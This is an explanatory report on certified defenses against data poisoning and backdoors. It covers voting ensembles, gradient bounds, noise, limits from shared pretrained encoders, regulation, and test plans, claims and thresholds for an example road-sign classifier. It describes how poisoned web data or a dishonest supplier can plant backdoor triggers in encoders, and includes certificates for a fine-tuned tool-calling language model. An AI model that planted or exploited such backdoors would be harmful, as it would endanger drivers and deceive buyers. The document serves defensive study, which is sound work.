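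A certificate from k models can't exceed k/2 changes, so certifying against more changes requires more models, each trained on less data. With 100 models, accuracy on GTSRB fell to 55.9%, and half of the test pictures could be certified against only 4 changes. On handwritten digits, which are much easier to learn, 3,000 models with 20 pictures each reached 93.4% accuracy and a median certificate of 509 changes.

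The accuracy lost to partitioning can sometimes be partly recovered. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applied partitioning to networks of linked items, such as papers that cite each other. On one such network, accuracy fell to just over 20% with 100 parts. When the models also learned from their own and each other's predictions on unlabeled items, accuracy generally recovered to between 70% and 80%.

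### Finite aggregation

In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) get larger certificates by using each training item in several models. They split the data into k × d parts and train k × d models, using each part to train d of them. With k = 50 and d = 32, there are 1,600 models, and each still learns from about 784 pictures. One poisoned picture reaches 32 of the 1,600 models, the same share of the vote as one model in 50.

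The gain comes from how those 32 models voted. Under partition aggregation, an attacker can pick a part whose only model votes for the winner, and each change then costs the winner two votes of its lead. Here, some of the 32 models usually vote for the runner-up already, and the attacker gains nothing by poisoning them. Measured in votes out of k, a poisoned item in part j narrows the gap by at most

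1 + w_j − r_j,

where w_j and r_j are the shares of that part's models that vote for the winner and for the runner-up.

If the votes split 76% to 18%, as in the example with 38 and 9 votes, and the models for every part split the same way, each change would reduce the winner's lead by 1.58 votes instead of 2. The certificate would then rise from 14 changes to 18. This is the best case, because an attacker would choose the parts whose models vote most heavily for the winner.

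On GTSRB with k = 50, this raised certified accuracy at 15 changes from 64.1% to 66.3%. The largest gain, 4.77 points, came with k = 100, where certified accuracy was still only 35%. Training 32 times as many models would take about 70 hours at the speed Levine and Feizi reported.

These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose different poison for every test picture. A real attacker has to choose one set of poison for all the pictures, so the accuracy over the whole test set may be higher than the certified figure. For a single change, Wang and colleagues calculated that partition aggregation with 50 models on GTSRB had a certified accuracy of 87.6% when each picture was treated separately and 88.0% when the test set was treated as a whole.

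### Recent improvements to voting

Some mistakes matter more than others. A driver who yields at a stop sign is in much less danger than one who doesn't slow down. A certificate can take this into account. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) calculates how many changes an attacker needs to produce one particular wrong answer. Suppose 50 models give 21 votes to "stop", 18 to "yield", 1 to "speed limit 50" and the rest to various other classes. Two changes could make "yield" win. Making "speed limit 50" win needs 13, because the attacker has to take votes from both leading classes until "speed limit 50" passes them.

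Ghitu and Wicker applied the method to a language model that chooses among 150 software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, on each. In the median test case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes to the fine-tuning data to get a different valid tool call, almost the maximum possible with 500 models. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 40% without fine-tuning. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3 when the models ran one after another.

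Voting often works better than its certificate guarantees. In another of their experiments, an existing attack poisoned 10% of the data that teaches a model which answers people prefer. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but at most 6% of the time against a vote of 20 models, although the certificate for 20 models covers at most ten changes.

*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) relaxes the assumption that one poisoned item is enough to control a model's vote. Its method, EnsembleCert, calculates how many wrong labels each model can withstand and adds this to the certificate. If every model could withstand nine wrong labels, an attacker would need ten to change each vote. With this method, a few robust models gave stronger guarantees than a very large number of weak ones. The exact calculation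 works only for very wide networks and only for wrong labels, so it doesn't cover planted pictures.

### Bounds on gradient-based training

Other certificates cover a single model trained by gradient descent, which uses the gradient, a measure of how each weight affects the error, at every step. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) compute a range for each weight at each step, from θ_L to θ_U, that contains every value the weight could have if up to n items in each batch were poisoned.

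Before training, θ_L and θ_U are equal. At each step, the method calculates the lowest and highest possible gradient, Δ_L and Δ_U, allowing for the poison in the current batch and for any weights within their present ranges. It then updates the range:

θ_L ← θ_L − αΔ_U and θ_U ← θ_U − αΔ_L,

where α is the step size. If a weight starts at 0.50, α is 0.1 and the gradient could be anything from −0.2 to 0.3, the new range is 0.47 to 0.52. If the attacker can insert arbitrary items, the training program must also cap each item's gradient, since otherwise the range would have no limit.

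After training, the method computes the range of scores each class could get on a test picture. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no permitted poison could have changed the prediction.

The calculation typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training and needs only one model. However, the ranges widen at every step because the method assumes the worst case for each weight separately, and no real attack could cause the worst case for all weights at once. Useful bounds therefore often require large batches or short training runs. The bounds are also weaker for many classes than for two, which is a disadvantage for a classifier with 40. In a comparison on handwritten digits with wrong labels, the method never beat partition aggregation, though partition aggregation used 3,000 models.

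Sosnin and colleagues also pretrained a small network to separate normal from abnormal eye scans, leaving out scans of the rarest disease. They then fine-tuned its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. If an attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch, the guaranteed accuracy was no higher than the network's accuracy before fine-tuning. *Abstract Gradient Training* tightens the bounds with mixed-integer programming, a slower but more precise kind of optimization, and suggests combining the bounds with voting.

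### Bounds from added noise

Deliberate noise in the training data can drown out small changes by an attacker. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, make many copies of a training set, add random noise to each, and clean it up with a diffusion model, an image generator that learned to remove noise. They train a model on every copy and take a vote. If σ is the strength of the noise and p is a cautious estimate of the winner's share of the vote, the prediction is safe against any changes to the pictures whose total size is below

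σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 99%, the limit is 0.58.

Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, which took 1.7 days on one A100 chip. Without poison, accuracy fell from 92% to 58% as they increased the noise. The limit is tiny and covers the changes to all images combined. Levine and Feizi note that for an earlier method that also adds noise, the largest certificate on 13,007 images of two digits corresponded to two pixels. A split-view attacker, who replaces whole images, would exceed such limits many times over.

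Training each model on a small random sample makes larger budgets possible. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, combine sampling with noise. If an attacker has poisoned m of n training items, the number s of poisoned items in a sample of k follows a binomial distribution. The poison can then change any class's share of the vote by at most

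Σ P(s) × [2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1],

summed over s from 0 to k, where Φ is the inverse of Φ⁻¹, and ε is the largest change the attacker may make to one picture.

Suppose 2% of the items are poisoned, each model gets a sample of 50, and σ equals ε. About 64% of the samples then contain poison. Without noise, a certificate must cover the case where the attacker controls all of those votes. The noise reduces the possible change to about 29 percentage points, so a lead of more than 58 points is safe.

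On handwritten 1s and 7s, certified accuracy was above 45% when an attacker could slightly alter 2% of the training images, about 260, and add an equally faint trigger to the test image. The certified accuracy of an older method without sampling had already fallen to zero by that point. When the attacker could make larger changes, the noise soon stopped helping and only the sampling still did. The certificates have a small chance of being wrong, because Rose and Oprea estimate the vote from a finite number of models.

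The table shows some of the results for these methods. The accuracy for tool choice is the share of test cases with a certificate.

| Method | Data | Poison budget | Certified accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition aggregation (Levine and Feizi) | Handwritten digits | 509 insertions or removals | 50% | 3,000 models |
| Partition aggregation (Wang and colleagues) | German road signs | 15 insertions or removals | 64% | 50 models |
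| Finite aggregation (Wang and colleagues) | German road signs | 15 insertions or removals | 66% | 1,600 models |
| Targeted certificates (Ghitu and Wicker) | Tool choice | 248 changes | 50% | 500 fine-tuned models |
| Gradient bounds (Sosnin and colleagues) | Eye scans, two classes | 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 | Same as before fine-tuning | Under twice one training run |
| Sampling and noise (Rose and Oprea) | Two handwritten digits | 260 slightly altered images | Over 45% | 10,000 models |

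### The shared-encoder problem

The road-sign company could easily apply partition aggregation to its own photographs. It would split them into 50 parts, train a classification layer on each part, and put all 50 layers on top of the encoder it downloaded. The certificate would cover poison in the company's photographs but not in the 400 million scraped pairs.

The derivation shows why. If one poisoned item can change m votes instead of one, it can narrow the gap by 2m, and the prediction is safe only if

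2mρ < n₁ − n₂.

A poisoned pretraining picture can change the encoder and, through it, all 50 votes. With m = 50, certifying a prediction against even one poisoned picture requires a gap of more than 100 votes, but the largest possible gap is 50. The certified budget for pretraining poison is therefore zero.

The certificate can look best on images that a poisoned encoder misrepresents. If the encoder represents a stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign, all 50 layers may vote for "speed limit". The calculation would then correctly certify that 24 insertions or removals among the company's own photographs could not change this wrong answer.

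Several published certificates have the same gap, because they take some earlier stage of training as clean:

| Work | Data the certificate covers | What it takes as clean |
|---|---|---|
| Levine and Feizi, version for wrong labels | Labels | All training pictures, and the encoder learned from them |
| Sosnin and colleagues, fine-tuning tests | Data for the last layers | The pretrained network |
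| Hong and colleagues | Faint changes to training pictures | The diffusion model, and any pretrained starting weights |
| Ghitu and Wicker | Fine-tuning examples | The pretrained language model |

These certificates are true but easy to misunderstand. The one in the experiment with software tools covers 249 changes to the fine-tuning data, or 0.5% of it, but no changes to the much larger dataset used to pretrain OLMo-2-1B. The 500 copies probably agreed so often after seeing only 100 examples each because they all started from that same pretrained model.

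A certificate for fine-tuning data is still useful when that data comes from strangers. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) assumed an encoder that was "fixed (and trustworthy)" and attacked only the layer on top. Adding 3% poisoned pictures lowered accuracy by 39 points when the classifier's task used a different dataset from pretraining. When the poisoned pictures had to look normal, accuracy fell by only 4 points. The road-sign company took and labeled its own photographs, so a certificate for fine-tuning data would cover the data it already trusts most.

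### Retraining in parts

The laboratory could close the gap by applying partition aggregation to the pretraining data. It would split the 400 million pairs into k parts and pretrain a separate encoder on each. If the company trusts its own photographs, it could then train a classification layer for each encoder on all of them and let the k classifiers vote. The laboratory could assign pairs to parts by web address, which a split-view attacker can't alter, so that a swapped picture counts as one change instead of two.

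Because the certificate can't exceed k/2, each poison budget requires a minimum number of encoders:

| Poisoned pairs | Encoders needed | Pairs per encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 2,000 | 200,000 |
| 40,000 | About 80,000 | 5,000 |
| 400,000 | About 800,000 | 500 |

These are minimums, since they assume all the encoders agree. Total training time might not rise much, because each pair would still go to only one encoder, but the accuracy would be very poor. Even the encoders trained on CC3M's 2.3 million pairs were weak. Splitting 400 million pairs into parts of that size would yield about 174 encoders and a certificate covering at most 87 poisoned pairs. Running 80,000 encoders is also impractical in a car, because at 5 milliseconds each they would take almost seven minutes per photograph.

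In the experiments above, the largest budget for arbitrary planted pictures is 509, about one-eightieth of the company's middle budget of 40,000. For wrong labels alone, Levine and Feizi certified a classifier that distinguishes two digits against changes to 5,952 of 13,007 labels. On road signs, the median certificate covered 20 planted pictures.

To certify a classifier against poison in 0.01% of the encoder's data, or 40,000 pairs, each model must learn from no more than about 5,000 items, however large the whole dataset is. An encoder that learns from captions needs vastly more. The road-sign result covers a larger share, 20 pictures or 0.05% of GTSRB, but a classifier of cropped road signs can learn a good deal from 784 labeled pictures.

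A better voting scheme may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. The paper proves this in several special cases but not in general. For the company, N/n is 40,000 only if about 10,000 pairs are enough to train a good encoder. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation and finite aggregation are within a constant factor of the best possible defense when used with the most data-efficient learner. The best hope for larger certificates would then be encoders that learn from far fewer examples.

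### Voting across encoders

The company could instead use existing encoders from different laboratories. Suppose it builds classifiers on three of them and all three label a photograph "stop". If poison changed one classifier's answer, "stop" would still win by two votes to one. The proof is the same as for partition aggregation, except that the budget counts compromised encoders. It holds whether the compromised encoder learned from 1,000 poisoned pairs or 400,000, or its supplier wrote the backdoor directly into the weights. If five classifiers agreed, the prediction would stay the same even if two of their encoders were compromised.

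The company's certified accuracy against one compromised encoder would be the share of test photographs that all three classifiers get right. If each is 94% accurate, that share must be between 82% and 94%, depending on how much their errors overlap. This compares well with the certificates on GTSRB, and running three encoders in a car is realistic.

The guarantee is much weaker against an attacker who plants pictures across the web. Three encoders trained on entirely separate data have a certified budget of only one poisoned picture, because two well-placed pictures could in theory corrupt two encoders. If two of the datasets share a picture, the budget falls to zero. Shared pictures are likely because, as Lu and colleagues point out, builders of large datasets usually crawl the web, for instance through Common Crawl. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can also serve the same poisoned picture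 to every laboratory that downloads from it.

Removing pictures that appear in more than one dataset would not be enough to keep the encoders from sharing a weak point. An attacker who controls 0.01% of the pictures on the web, spread over many sites, would probably still plant thousands in each large dataset. The encoders also share a weak point if one is a fine-tuned copy of another, or if two laboratories filtered their data with the same older encoder.

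Voting across encoders therefore gives a strong guarantee against one dishonest supplier or one tampered file, but only if the other encoders are independent. To extend this guarantee to web poisoning, the company would need evidence that the attacker could not have reached most of the encoders. It could choose one trained on licensed photographs, another on pictures from a camera fleet, and only one on a web crawl. Domain records and download dates could support the claim that two web datasets were not poisoned by the same attack, but they would not prove it.

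### Small trusted pretraining sets

An encoder trained without web pictures can't inherit poison from them. Trusted collections are small, though this may be acceptable for a narrow task. In the version of their method for wrong labels, Levine and Feizi trained an encoder on GTSRB's own 39,209 training pictures without using the labels. They then divided the labels among 50 simple classifiers on top of it. The classifiers' combined vote was 97.1% accurate, compared with 89.2% when each of the 50 models was trained from scratch on its own part of the data.

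If the pictures come from the company's own cameras and never leave its control, it is reasonable to assume they are clean. A certificate for the labels then covers the main remaining risk, for example if an outside firm labels the pictures. With 400 classifiers, accuracy on GTSRB was 95.8%, and half the test pictures were certified against 176 wrong labels.

This is encouraging, but GTSRB's training and test pictures come from the same collection, and its signs are already cropped out of the street scene. An encoder trained on 39,209 such pictures may work poorly on pictures with snow, unusual cameras or foreign signs, which a web encoder's training data probably includes. The company can measure the difference by training an encoder on its own unlabeled camera footage, then testing a classifier built on it and one built on the web encoder on the same 10,000 photographs. If the new classifier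 got 92% right instead of 94%, avoiding web poison altogether would mean about 200 more errors.

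## Writing the test plan and the accuracy claim

The road-sign company can scan its encoder and test the finished classifier, but no mathematical bound covers poison in the 400 million scraped pairs. Before it sells the classifier, it has to decide which results are good enough and how to describe them to customers. Official guidance helps with parts of this, but most of that guidance assumes testers can examine the training data.

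### Official guidance and law

The US Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on developmental testing has a checklist for training data, which includes whether the data are free from poisoning. The guidebook suggests using plots and statistical summaries to find problems, but these would be unlikely to reveal 1,000 ordinary-looking poisoned pictures among 400 million. It also notes that nobody had yet issued official guidance on how to meet the department's requirements for verifying data.

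The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational testing, which examines a complete system under realistic conditions. Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning, and program managers must give testers access to the training data. Testers also need an independent test set that developers never see and that shares no items with the training data. If an encoder's training pictures are secret, the test set needs new photographs taken after the encoder's release.

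The manual defines training datasets as the data developers use to train a model for a specific military application, and its procedures don't mention pretrained models. A contractor could hand over every picture used in fine-tuning, withhold everything about pretraining, and still arguably comply with the manual.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a report for the US Air Force, had already concluded that testing for every possible trigger was intractable. It recommended held-out test data for detecting attacks that lower general performance. Against backdoors, it relied on monitoring and on making attacks difficult, for example by keeping attackers away from the training data, which is impossible when the data is scraped from public websites.

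*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defenses. It is meant to give later standards a common vocabulary, so it isn't a test procedure. According to the OECD's summary, the taxonomy covers poisoning under predictive AI and supply-chain attacks under generative AI. A road-sign classifier built on a downloaded encoder is predictive AI with a supply-chain problem, so its testers need both parts.

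The joint guidance from NSA and its partner agencies says that developers of pretrained models should be able to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data, and that buyers should be cautious about models without such assurances. This certification is weak because it covers only known problems, so a developer that never checked its data could truthfully sign it. The guidance also recommends that developers provide test results for their filtering methods, which would be much more informative.

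The agencies advise organizations not to use a web-crawled dataset they can't investigate properly. For a model trained on such a dataset, they recommend only caution. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, encourages defense contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance but doesn't oblige anyone to follow it.

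The EU's AI Act is binding and requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Their security measures must address data poisoning and poisoned pretrained components "where appropriate". The article doesn't specify a confidence interval, a test population or a test for poison.

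The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety law. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to the EU's separate vehicle approval rules. But the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components in cars.

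### Three policies on unverifiable data

These texts leave open whether a buyer should accept a model whose training data nobody outside the laboratory can check. One policy is to refuse such models wherever a wrong answer could kill or injure someone. Ordinary errors are scattered across many roads, but an attacker can choose a busy junction and a trigger that no tester has listed. An encoder trained only on trusted pictures avoids the problem, and one such encoder did well on a benchmark of German road signs.

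Refusal can be expensive, however. Suppose a classifier built on a trusted encoder gets 92% of signs right instead of 94%. That means 20,000 more errors per million signs. Suppose also that the web encoder has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, that one sign in 10,000 has the attacker's sticker, and that the sticker lowers accuracy from 94% to 3%. The expected number of extra errors per million signs is then

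1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.91 = 0.91.

On these assumptions, refusal reduces harm only if one of the attacker's errors does at least 22,000 times as much damage as an ordinary one. If the accuracy gap were 0.1 points instead of 2, the factor would be about 1,100. Such factors aren't absurd, since most misread signs have no consequences and an attacker would be trying to cause a crash. But they show that the argument for refusal depends heavily on having a good alternative.

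Another policy is to accept the model, test its behavior and limit what it can do. The main argument for limits is that they also work against triggers nobody has thought of. If the classifier only shows signs on a dashboard, no sticker can make the car brake. The company also keeps the web encoder's better performance on unusual pictures, which may prevent more accidents than an attacker would cause. But limits tend to erode. An engineer may connect next year's cruise control to the display's output without knowing why the company restricted its use, and drivers who have learned to trust the display may stop checking the signs themselves.

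The third policy is to treat unverifiable data like any other supplier risk. Carmakers already use contracts, certificates, second suppliers and recalls to manage the risk from chips, compilers and brake parts that they can't fully inspect. NSA and its partners also treat poisoning as a supply-chain matter. The National Academies note that traditional cyber threats frequently outweigh the new ones from AI. Nobody has yet reported a deliberate backdoor planted through web data, so a large program against such backdoors could take money from more urgent work, such as securing the servers that send software updates to cars.

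The comparison with other suppliers has limits because a laboratory can't vouch for 400 million pictures it has never examined, whereas a brake manufacturer can test its own parts. A company that downloads a free encoder also usually has no contract with the laboratory, so it has nobody to hold responsible.

The company can find out most of the facts it needs to choose between these policies. Refusal makes sense if a trusted encoder is nearly as accurate and a wrong answer would lead directly to a dangerous action. Acceptance with tests and limits is better if an independent safeguard can catch wrong answers and trials with planted poison show that the tests find weak backdoors as well as strong ones. Ordinary supplier management is enough if errors do little harm and can be reversed, and the supplier keeps good records and can replace a bad model quickly.

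*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes matching duties on data and robustness to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. By that standard, a company can reasonably follow different policies for different products, even if the products use the same encoder.

### Intended use, attacker and data

The company should finish its test plan before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the engineers may be tempted to choose thresholds that the classifier happens to meet.

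The plan starts with the intended use. The company is considering two products: a driver aid that shows the latest sign on the dashboard, and an automatic braking system that stops the car if the classifier reads a stop sign and the driver doesn't slow down. The plan should state the country, the camera, the seasons and the lighting, and describe what happens after each kind of wrong answer. The Department of Defense's guidebook treats approval of data and models as valid only for a specific use, and the company should do the same.

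The next entry describes the attacker. The company plans for someone who planted pictures in the web data, at each of its three poison budgets, and separately for a dishonest supplier. It assumes the attacker can put stickers on signs but can't alter the camera's digital output. The plan has to state this assumption because it excludes the faint pixel patterns that some published attacks use.

The plan then records the grade of the inherited data, which is still "unverifiable" for this encoder. The laboratory might share more information with a paying customer.

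### Contract terms

The Department of Defense's manual lists items that testers should try to secure in contracts, including the training and validation datasets, the trained weights, the training methods, and access to the developer's version-tracking system. Developers may regard some of these as trade secrets. The guidebook suggests asking for bids with different levels of data sharing, so that the buyer can compare the price of more information with the testing it would save.

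The EU's AI Act also requires the maker of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the maker needs. The EU has made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Many free and open-source components are exempt, so the duty may not help a company that downloads a public encoder.

For a commercial version of the encoder, the road-sign company could ask for these terms:

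- The laboratory keeps the web address, download date and cryptographic hash of every training picture for as long as customers use the encoder. An independent auditor may examine the stored pictures, draw samples and run queries.
- The laboratory signs a description of its searches for poison, including the budget it assumed and the detection rate. It also names any older models that it used to filter the data or set the starting weights.
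- Every release has its own version number, signed hashes and a list of changes to the data and training. The laboratory never replaces a file under the same number, and old versions remain available for testing.
- The laboratory informs customers within ten days if it learns of poisoned training data or releases a version from which it has removed data.
- The company may scan the encoder, plant poison in copies for its own trials, and show the results to auditors.

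If the laboratory won't reveal its list of pictures, it could provide a fingerprint of the dataset. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool for this, based on a method called MinHash. In its usual form, MinHash runs every item through many hash functions and keeps the smallest value that each function produces. For two datasets A and B, the expected share of matching values is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

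the number of items in both datasets divided by the number in at least one of them. An auditor can therefore compare two datasets without seeing the items.

About 183 million of LAION-400M's pictures changed between its release and August 2022, so 1,000-value fingerprints of downloads from those two dates would match on only about 37% of values. That difference is enough to show which download the laboratory used. But if an attacker had replaced 40,000 pictures, an average of only 0.2 values would differ, with an 82% chance that none would. The fingerprint also doesn't prove that the laboratory trained the encoder on that dataset.

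### Scans, tests and bounds

For each scan, the plan gives the version, the settings and what the company will do if the scan raises an alarm. The company will run DECREE on the encoder and CLIP-Inspector on the finished classifier. It will also run both scans on copies with planted backdoors to estimate how often each scan misses one.

After fine-tuning, the company measures clean accuracy, accuracy for each class and condition, and flip rates for a list of triggers. The Department of Defense's manual recommends giving the test data to a trusted agent who withholds it from the developers. The road-sign company can appoint someone outside the engineering team as this agent. Until the company decides whether to release a version, the agent should report only whether it passed, not which signs it misread, so that the engineers can't tune the model to the test photographs.

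The manual also recommends combinatorial testing, which checks for failures that depend on several conditions at once. For example, a sticker might trigger a backdoor only in low sun. With 50 triggers, four kinds of weather, three distances and three light levels, there are 1,800 combinations. Engineers can cover every pair of conditions at least once with only 200. That test would be a ninth of the size, but it could miss a backdoor that needs three particular conditions.

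The entry for mathematical bounds lists each certificate and the data it covers. For the pretraining data, the entry is "none", because readers could take a blank to mean that nobody had checked.

### Thresholds, monitoring and retesting

Each threshold should apply to the end of the confidence interval that is less favorable to the classifier. Suppose the plan allows a flip rate of at most 1%, and a sticker flips one of the 200 signs tested. The measured rate is 0.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 2.4%, so the classifier fails. The engineers can test more signs, but they can't offset a failure with a good result elsewhere, such as high clean accuracy, because that doesn't make the sticker less dangerous.

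After release, the company has to monitor the classifier. NSA and its partners suggest that slow changes in performance are more likely to come from gradual drift in the input data, and abrupt ones from an attack. This distinction is a poor guide for a backdoor that was already in the encoder, because a rare trigger barely changes the overall error rate.

An attack is much easier to see at the sign that carries the trigger, where nearly every car's reading suddenly differs from the map and from the previous day's readings. The company should therefore compare results by location. Mud or a new sign could cause the same alarm, so someone has to look at the photographs. The National Academies recommend testing the monitor with a simulated backdoor. The company could feed the monitor results from one of the deliberately poisoned classifiers and count how many cars pass the sign before the alarm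 goes off.

The Department of Defense's manual also recommends being able to disengage a system or go back to an earlier version if problems appear. An earlier version of the road-sign classifier would be little help if it used the same encoder, so the company needs a fallback built on a different encoder or a way to turn off the feature.

The plan should also list the changes that require new tests. NSA and its partners call for verification and validation whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. The Department of Defense's manual also mentions new sensors and the compression or conversion of a model for different hardware.

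| Change | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| New encoder version, or a file with a different hash | Everything, including the grade of the data |
| New fine-tuning, repair or unlearning | Scans of every model whose weights changed, trigger tests, and accuracy by class and condition |
| Compression or conversion for another chip | Trigger tests and all accuracy figures, on the converted model |
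| New camera or country | All accuracy figures on new photographs, and trigger tests on real signs |
| New use of the classifier's output | The list of harms and thresholds, then any test that no longer meets them |
| Newly published attack or scan | The matching trigger test or scan |
| Report of poison in the index | The grade of the data, and tests for that attack |
| Unexplained alarm at one location | Tests with the object or pattern found on that sign |

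Frequent retesting makes a test set less reliable, because the engineers gradually learn which changes improve the score. The manual says the independent test set should grow over time, and the company could also replace a fifth of the test photographs each year.

### Wording the claim

Suppose the company carries out this plan. All the results that follow are invented. The classifier reads 9,400 of 10,000 signs correctly, and neither scan raises an alarm.

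In the trigger tests, a strip of black tape has the worst result, moving 6 of 691 signs into one class. A gray strip of the same size moves 5, so the tape probably causes errors by covering part of the sign. The company's classifier is least accurate on speed-limit signs in snow, getting 264 of 300 photographs right. A classifier built on another laboratory's encoder gets 269 right. Only the company's classifier is wrong on 14 of the photographs, and only the other one is wrong on 9. If the two were equally accurate, a result at least this bad for the company's classifier would occur about 20% of the time, so the difference isn't evidence of targeted poisoning.

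The company's brochure might summarize all this as "94% accurate". A customer could take that to mean 94% on any sign, including one that somebody has tampered with. A complete claim for the driver aid could read:

> Classifier version 1.0, for showing road signs on a dashboard, correctly read 9,400 of 10,000 signs, or 94.0% (95% confidence interval: 93.5% to 94.5%). The company photographed a random sample of signs, once each, on public roads in one country over twelve months, using the camera installed in its cars. It took all the photographs after the encoder's release. Of the groups tested, the classifier did worst on speed-limit signs in snow, reading 264 of 300 correctly, or 88% (84% to 91%). The company also tested 50 triggers made from stickers, tape and paint, each on 691 signs. With 95% confidence, none of them moves more than 3.5% of signs into any one class. The company did not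 test patterns added to the camera's digital output. The encoder learned from 400 million web pictures that nobody outside the laboratory has examined, so its data grade is "unverifiable". Two scans, DECREE and CLIP-Inspector, found no backdoor. In a trial on copies of the encoder, they found 9 of 10 strong planted backdoors and 3 of 10 weak ones, and wrongly flagged 1 of 10 copies without planted poison. These results do not limit the error rate on signs with an untested trigger, and no mathematical bound covers poison in the pretraining data. This claim applies only to the model files with the attached hashes.

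The 3.5% bound is much higher than the measured 6 in 691 because it has to hold for 2,000 flip rates at once (50 triggers times 40 classes). If the chance of a backdoor was 2% before the scans, the two clean results reduce it to about 0.2% for an attacker who makes strong backdoors, but only to 1.6% for one who makes weak ones. These figures are rough because there were only ten copies of each kind.

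A dashboard manual has no room for the full claim, but it could say, "This system reads 94% of ordinary signs correctly. It may misread signs that someone has altered. The makers could not check all the data used to train it." The full claim should be available to anyone who buys the classifier or builds it into another product.

### Driver aid or automatic braking

The company sets different thresholds for its two products. These are also invented:

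| Measure | Driver aid | Automatic braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, lower limit | At least 93% | At least 93% | 93.5% |
| Speed-limit signs in snow, lower limit | At least 80% | At least 80% | 84% |
| Other signs read as "stop" without a trigger, upper limit | At most 1% | At most 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Flip rate for any listed trigger and class, upper limit | At most 5% | At most 1% | 3.5% |
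| Strong planted backdoors found by the scans, lower limit | At least 50% | At least 90% | 61% |
| Grade of the inherited data | Any, if the claim states it | At least partly verified | Unverifiable |
| Protection if the encoder has a backdoor | Driver sees the real sign | Independent check before braking | None for braking |

The classifier is good enough for both products on ordinary photographs. The braking system needs an especially low rate of false "stop" readings, because a car that brakes hard on a fast road may cause a crash. If the system misses a real stop sign, the driver can still brake.

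The company can release the driver aid if no other system in the car uses its output. It should not release the braking system with this encoder. A sticker that makes the classifier label a speed-limit sign as a stop sign could stop every equipped car that passes, and the driver would have little time to react. Testing more signs might lower the 3.5%, but it wouldn't verify the data or provide an independent check.

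The European Union's 2026 amendment makes a similar distinction. An AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is meant solely to assist the user. Automatic braking clearly has a safety function, while a dashboard display might count as assistance. The company should still watch how people use the display, because some drivers will rely on it even if the company calls it an aid.

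The company could make the braking system acceptable in two ways. It could build the system on an encoder trained only on its own camera footage, if that encoder meets the accuracy thresholds. Or it could use classifiers built on three encoders from different laboratories and have the car brake only if all three classifiers output "stop". A backdoor in one encoder could then prevent the car from braking automatically, but it couldn't cause a false stop unless the other two classifiers also wrongly output "stop". This setup protects against web poisoning only if at least one encoder was trained on data that the attacker couldn't reach.

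If all three classifiers correctly read only 88% of stop signs, the system will ignore the other 12% because it requires them to agree. The company could sell it as a backup for an inattentive driver, but not as a replacement for the driver.
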